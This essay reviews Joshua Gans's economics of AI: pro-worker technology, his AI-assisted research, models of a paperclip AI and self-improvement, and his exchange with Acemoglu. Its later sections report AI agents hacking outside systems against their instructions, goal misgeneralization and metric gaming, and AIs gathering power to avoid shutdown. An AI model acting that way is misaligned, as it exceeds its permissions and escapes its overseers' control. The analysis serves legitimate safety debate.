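If the effect on workers depends on how firms use AI, governments might try to steer that use. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson made that case in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it "make[s] human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities." In their view, only technology that creates new tasks for people is sure to do this. For example, fiber optic cables and lighting that detects occupancy gave electricians complicated new systems to plan, install and maintain. Tools that make workers better at their current tasks can still hurt some of them, as can tools that let beginners do work that used to require an expert.

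*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives evidence that expertise matters in this way. It compares two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers had taken over. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32%, as the job became more specialized. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175%, as the job opened up to more people. A change that lets more people do a job can therefore lower its wages.

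In early 2026, Gans wrote in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper had annoyed him. He shares its aim of a more equal economy and somewhat prefers technologies that raise labor's share of income. But he found a paradox in its definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise commands a high price when it is scarce, and a technology that expands what workers can do makes it less scarce. Nobody calls universal education anti-worker, even though it has the same effect. People who could read once earned a premium, which they lost when everybody learned to.

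Gans thinks economists should begin by asking what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels. He saw no clear connection between such a failure and the paper's proposals, which include tax reform, more competition and stronger protection against the theft of expertise. He also doubted that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will help workers.

His objection to the definition is sound. The comparison with schools is a weaker answer for someone in mid-career whose expertise suddenly loses its value, even if workers as a whole gain. Tax reform may also pass his own test, since a tax system that favors buying software over hiring people would push firms toward too much automation. Later in 2026, Gans described a market failure of the kind he had asked for. In *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), a developer publicly demonstrates a machine before licensing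 it, and people who do the same work come to find their work less meaningful. The developer does not pay for that loss and even profits from it, because the human alternative is now worth less. A machine can therefore be profitable to develop and still do more harm than good.

### Does judgment stay human?

In most of these papers, the people who do well have judgment that machines lack. AI agents now work for hours on a single task and make many choices nobody specified beforehand, so it is no longer obvious that judgment will remain a human advantage.

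Gans expects much of the judgment used in work to remain with people. To automate a process fully, someone has to specify the judgment in advance. In the *Bicycles* paper, he and his coauthors argue that better tools may make full automation less likely because they make a person's judgment on the spot more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he writes that judgment can remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services, while clerical workers may face more direct displacement.

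But the *Bicycles* paper also accepts that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment. An agent that rereads its own program, finds a weakness and fixes it is doing what the paper calls opportunity judgment. The model represents that ability as a probability, which could be higher for software than for its user. Kasy points out that developers typically build AI to make decisions without human involvement once somebody has set the objective. Bryan, who has written test questions for one of the large AI companies, told Justified Posteriors that he was running out of questions the models could not answer, and that he could not write a test on a computer that he was confident AI would fail.

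Gans uses the word "judgment" for two things. One is a skill, such as seeing which draft is better or which problem is worth solving, and AI can acquire skills. The other is what a person wants, which an AI can predict but has no authority to decide. Knowing what one wants is not a job, though, because a firm's owner can tell an AI what to aim for without hiring anyone. If only this second kind of judgment stays human, it protects people's right to decide much better than it protects their wages.

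### Writing papers with AI

Gans has tested AI in his own research. When OpenAI released o1-pro, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, he tried to produce a publishable paper in under an hour from an idea he did not take very seriously. *Economics Letters* published it. He then spent 2025 working through his list of undeveloped ideas with AI as fast as he could, skipping the usual discussions with colleagues and sending the results straight to journals.

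In *Reflections on Vibe Researching*, published in January 2026, Gans called his experiment in fast research without much human input a failure. He had written many working papers and discarded many more. Journals had accepted a few, but no top journal had. He had checked the algebra carefully, but some papers had subtler faults, such as an incomplete account of what the players in a game know, and usually only one referee noticed. The AI models' false results were also worded so confidently that he spent days believing he had proved something when he had not.

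His bigger problem was that nothing made him drop weak ideas. Researchers normally have to ask whether a difficult project is worth the effort, but AI removed most of the effort. He finished papers on waiting at airports and leaving theaters, then learned from referees that they were less interesting than he had thought. He also padded better papers because extra sections were so easy to write. A colleague called him "a font for OK ideas." In sex-drugs-economics' *Lessons from Joshua Gans on AI for economics research* (2026), another economist added that finishing weak ideas takes time away from better ones, but had found that careful use of AI saved time on dead ends.

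AI also helped Gans with some of his better work. He used it to get through a very dense paper by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, whose model of knowledge is the basis of *Genius on Demand*. He still uses AI from the start of a project, but now puts a paper aside for at least a month and discusses it with colleagues before releasing it.

He concluded that human taste in research would matter even if the models improved greatly. His year is weak evidence for that. He needed better judgment than he was using, and his referees, whom he presumed to be human, supplied some of it. But he did not test whether asking a later model for harsh criticism could have produced advice to drop the paper about theaters.

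Gans also sells an AI tool for teaching through All Day TA, his company with Bryan. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson had cited an AI tool for teachers as an example of pro-worker technology, because it could free teachers to focus where students need them most, and schools might then want to hire more teachers. Gans wrote that he would like to believe this, but that such a tool might also let more people teach well, making teaching skill less scarce. He did not think anyone could be sure which would happen.

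## Does he think advanced AI is dangerous, and who does he think can control it?

Gans thinks AI carries serious risks, but he does not expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone. He worries more about malicious people using weaker systems before a superintelligence exists. He also doubts that a well-meaning company can keep dangerous AI off the market.

### Would a paperclip AI build something stronger than itself?

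The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it became superintelligent, it could turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It could harm people without hating them, because they use resources it could put into paperclips. Even an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might use up everything checking its count, because it could never be certain the count was correct.

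Bostrom's story illustrates the control problem, the difficulty of ensuring that an AI more powerful than its maker does not act against its maker's interests. To an economist this is an extreme principal-agent problem, and the usual remedies are too imperfect to rule out a catastrophe. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) therefore asked instead what such an AI would choose to do if nobody could control it. He reissued the paper through the NBER in 2018 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026.

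He started from a model by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein of a "jungle" without trade or law, where the stronger take whatever they like from the weaker. The stronger lose nothing by taking, and the weak cannot band together. If an AI is stronger than every human and always wants more, it ends up with everything.

But a new paperclip AI would start with no strength and would have to use resources to gain some. As an invented example, suppose ten people hold 10 units of metal each. The AI can overpower the weakest without using any metal, and each stronger person requires 1 unit more than the last. It will take all 100 units, use 45 of them to gain strength, and have 55 left for paperclips. If each person instead requires 3 units more than the last, the AI stops after four people, because overpowering the fifth would use 12 units and gain only 10. Disaster follows if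 the AI can keep gaining strength using fewer resources than it captures.

Gans then added two assumptions to this account of an AI that makes itself stronger. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals. He bases this on the division of labor, since a specialist should do better at any mental task, including improving an AI. The second is that gaining power takes an AI built for that purpose.

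Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI is in the same position as the human who switched it on. Suppose it creates a power AI to seize metal from people. The power AI has the goal of gaining power and will be stronger than its maker. It takes the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's and uses them to gain more power. The paperclip AI makes no paperclips, whereas it would have made some if it had left the power AI switched off. If it is intelligent enough to foresee this, it will never build one.

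A paperclip AI will still build research AIs, for example to find out how to make paperclips from wood. A research AI has no power to take anything, so its maker can withhold resources from it, and the research AI has the same reason not to build a power AI. The paperclip AI would then have to trade for its metal, and Gans concluded that its existence could not make people worse off.

### How much depends on the assumptions

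Gans conceded that an AI might be better than humans at passing on its goals, and that it could tell the power AI to collect metal, hand it over and stop. But he argued that the power AI could never be sure its job was done, and since being switched off might be permanent, it would keep running and gathering power just in case. He thought this made the problem as hard for an AI as for a human, but he had not proved it.

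The other, more serious weak point is that an AI might improve without becoming a separate agent, keeping its original goal as it learned. Gans acknowledged that the paper does not establish whether this is possible. If it is, the disaster in the earlier part of the model returns. He described the result as a set of conditions that would give some assurance if they held, and did not mean it as a call for complacency.

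There is also a problem with how the AI weighs its chances. In Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a blog post on the paper, Gans wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it took the risk. But an AI that values every extra paperclip equally should accept terrible odds. Suppose it can safely make a billion paperclips, or build a stronger AI that has one chance in a million of staying loyal and making 10²⁰:

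10²⁰ × 1/1,000,000 = 10¹⁴ paperclips on average

That is a hundred thousand times the billion it could get safely. Human researchers who doubt their own solution to the control problem can wait for someone with similar values to find a better one, but the paperclip AI can't, because no one else shares its goal. Its caution makes sense only if the chance of success is practically zero, which the assumptions of Gans's proof guarantee, or if it cares much less about additional paperclips once it has plenty. The AI in Bostrom's story keeps caring about additional paperclips however many it has.

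Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considered Gans's assumptions strong and debatable, and tried to reach a similar conclusion without them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he first argues that an AI can't prevent its successor from becoming a rival simply by giving it a copy of its own goal. If the goal is "make as many paperclips as I can", the copy will want to make its *own* paperclips.

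Sharing a single goal might not work either, because an AI does not necessarily learn the goal its trainers reward. Salib describes an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so picking up every key helped it earn more reward. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI cannot simply copy a goal it learned this way, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

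Salib expects AIs to learn to recognize this danger before they learn how to improve themselves, and to solve the control problem last. If so, an AI of roughly human ability would prefer to stop improving itself until it had found a solution. If AIs solved the control problem first, they would have no reason to stop.

Salib's argument is better than Gans's because it explains why an AI would have trouble controlling its successor, but the gamble is still a problem for it. An AI's preferences also matter only if the AI gets to decide. Salib accepts that people could build a dangerous superintelligence without any help from AI, and a company that wants a stronger model will not leave that decision to its current one.

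### Why a well-meaning company cannot contain it

Some people who fear advanced AI have tried to build it first, and safely. OpenAI began with that aim, under a board that was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned and most of the directors left. While commentators argued about who was to blame, Gans wondered whether the plan could have worked even if everyone had behaved well.

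In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, published in *Management Science*, Gans (2025) finds that socially minded governance fails to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), both in the race to build it and in the market afterwards, even under favorable assumptions. He assumes that the dangers of AGI are real, that a safe version is possible, and that some funders will give up profit to provide it. These funders want as little use as possible of "unrestricted" AGI, the harmful kind, but their organization has to cover its costs.

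A few weeks after the crisis, Gans explained the reasoning in plain language in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* A firm that cares only about profit and has no competitor would sell both a safe AI and an unrestricted one, because some customers will pay extra for the unrestricted version and the safe version brings in everyone else. A socially minded organization would sell only the safe version.

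As an invented example, suppose 40 customers would pay 10 for the unrestricted version and 4 for the safe one, while another 60 would pay 4 for either. The for-profit firm sells the unrestricted version to the first group and the safe version to the second, and earns 400 + 240 = 640. The socially minded organization sells the safe version to all 100 and earns 400. The firm can therefore spend up to 640 on winning the race without losing money, while its rival can spend only 400.

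The socially minded organization might develop its product first by luck. The for-profit firm would then stay out if competition left it too little revenue to recover its development costs, and the dangerous product would not reach the market. Gans thought the firm would more likely enter anyway, drop its own safe version and cut the price of the unrestricted one to compete, so more people would use the dangerous product. The organization could avoid this by charging a high price, but then it would change nothing. An organization that foresees this has little reason to race hard.

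Gans softened his conclusion slightly between the first draft and the published version. In the 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, he wrote that the organization would have "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimize the use of unrestricted AGI once it had competitors. By 2025 he had concluded that it could do so, but only at a prohibitive financial cost. A funder willing to lose enormous sums indefinitely could therefore make this possible, though the funders in the model expect to break even.

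Gans thought such efforts might have the modest benefit of making safe products easier to develop, which profit-seeking firms would then sell to customers who don't need the unrestricted kind. For lasting safety, he thought the argument pointed to a project run by governments, "and a global one at that". With the invented numbers, if a government bans the unrestricted version, the for-profit firm can also earn only 400, so it loses its advantage in the race. But the ban has to hold wherever a firm might set up.

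In the model, harm grows with the number of people using the unrestricted product, which suits fraud or propaganda better than a single catastrophe. The model also assumes that making AGI safe is cheap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a later model by other economists, drops this assumption. Firms have to divide their resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same resources, they put more into speed. If safety is expensive as well as unprofitable, the case for leaving it to well-meaning companies is even weaker.

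### Why he does not lie awake over superintelligence

In public, Gans has been more relaxed about AI than the arguments in either paper require. In June 2023 he attended a debate in Toronto on whether AI research threatens humanity's existence. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued that it does, against Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Gans wrote that he sided with LeCun and Mitchell both before and after the debate, but thought all four speakers had been superficial. He gave three reasons of his own for not worrying.

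One of Gans's arguments is that killing everyone would be difficult and of little use. A patient machine could find far more resources in space than on Earth, and it would be wise not to wreck the Earth if it did not yet know what it might need from there. This argument addresses only the fear of extinction. Gans allowed that a machine might control people in some other way, and that they probably wouldn't notice.

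His second reason is a weaker form of the argument from the 2017 paper, where he said that the machine would refuse to build anything dangerous. In the new version, it would either stop improving or look for a way to solve its own control problem. That search would take time and give people a chance to respond, though no one knows how much time they would have. This version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the AI turning down every gamble.

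The third is that nobody has seen any alien superintelligences. If such machines regularly destroyed their makers and spread through space, some should have arrived by now. But they would also be absent if intelligent life is very rare, in which case their absence is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

Gans made a different argument in September 2025, after an NBER conference on the economics of transformative AI. The economist Chad Jones had argued in a paper there that significantly reducing the risk of extinction from AI would be worth at least $100 billion. Jones noted that the United States had given up about 4% of its GDP to limit deaths from Covid, and that the usual value of a life, around $10 million, would justify spending about 5% on the risk from AI. Judy Chevalier replied that society's spending on asteroid protection implies a value of life closer to $750,000.

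Gans thought the only known way to reduce the risk was to slow AI development dramatically, and that this would not happen because AI is too valuable. He also used AI's value to question the risk itself. In his telling of the usual story, a superintelligence kills people because it believes they threaten its existence. He argued that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable, so the machine has no reason to fear them and would become dangerous only once it stopped being useful.

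In Gans's own model, the paperclip AI in the jungle takes people's metal to make paperclips, regardless of what they feel or know about the AI. His argument would work there only if people were valuable to the AI, and their dependence on it does not make them valuable. The argument also doesn't fully answer the story about fear, because people may value AI in general and still switch off a particular system when a better one comes along.

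In the same post he wrote that the serious risks come earlier, when AI is strong enough for malicious people to do harm with it, and that these deserve more attention. This fits his model better than the argument about fear does. The proof shows that a paperclip AI has a reason not to build a power AI, but it does not rule out a person building one. A sensible person would be afraid to, for the same reason as the paperclip AI, but on Digitopoly in 2017 Gans had already assumed that somebody would switch on a dangerous AI anyway.

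### Walls or experiments? The exchange with Acemoglu

By autumn 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Acemoglu (2026) argued in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that the cause was "distorted intelligence", and that the models were badly trained rather than too advanced. Laboratories reward a model for scoring well on narrow measures, such as completed tasks or users' approval, and it learns to score well by any means. In the Hugging Face case, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its instructions, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

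Acemoglu suspected that the training method makes this worse. To improve a model at law or programming, laboratories adjust the whole model, which may unpredictably distort its behavior elsewhere. He admitted that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. He wanted simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work.

Acemoglu then posted a daily series of questions about AI on Twitter, and Gans answered each one. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, which collects the posts, Gans (2026) rejected the choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence. Bostrom's paperclip AI is both, since it pursues a badly chosen goal with enormous ability. AI safety researchers have traditionally feared that combination.

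He also objected to the remedy, which he described as putting "walls" around the use of AI instead of guardrails in its training. He wrote that this approach makes sense for a dangerous pathogen, but that for AI it would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few people. He thought that if governments or the industry had taken it from the start, most people would not be using AI. He preferred to let people use it and deal with the harms afterwards, and was optimistic because people have learned to live with one another "with all their distortions".

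Gans disclosed that he was biased, because he thought very cautious rules would surely have ruled out All Day TA. That outcome is less certain than he suggests, since a teaching assistant for a single course is close to the kind of confined product Acemoglu recommends.

The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. Societies manage people partly by restricting in advance what they may do, through medical licences and rules on who may handle explosives, and they can punish offenders afterwards because no single offender is stronger than everyone else. In Gans's jungle, the weak have no remedy once something stronger has taken their resources. His approach suits mistakes that people can notice and reverse, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. It offers much less protection against an AI that could seize power or help someone make a biological weapon. Acemoglu has not shown that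 confining models would have prevented the break-ins, or said what would be lost by giving up general-purpose ones.

Gans and Acemoglu came closer to agreeing on who chooses an AI's objectives. Acemoglu had asked whose objectives the models should serve, since the interests of wealthy AI executives differ from those of American workers and people in poor countries. Gans thought science fiction had missed this question by imagining machines with minds of their own. He and his coauthors had argued in *Prediction Machines* that a person always chooses what a machine learning system aims for. The people who rate a model's answers during training also build their own judgment into it. The laboratories' choices therefore reach everyone who uses their products, and Gans accepted that users may not notice the bias. He cited the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic had written a "constitution"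 for its models without anything like a public convention.

In his second question, Acemoglu went further, writing that if AI is even half as important as its makers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He was not persuaded that the subject is too complicated for citizens, or that competition between laboratories and their leaders' good intentions would be enough. Gans's governance paper supports Acemoglu on the last point, because in it competition overrides good intentions even when safety costs little.
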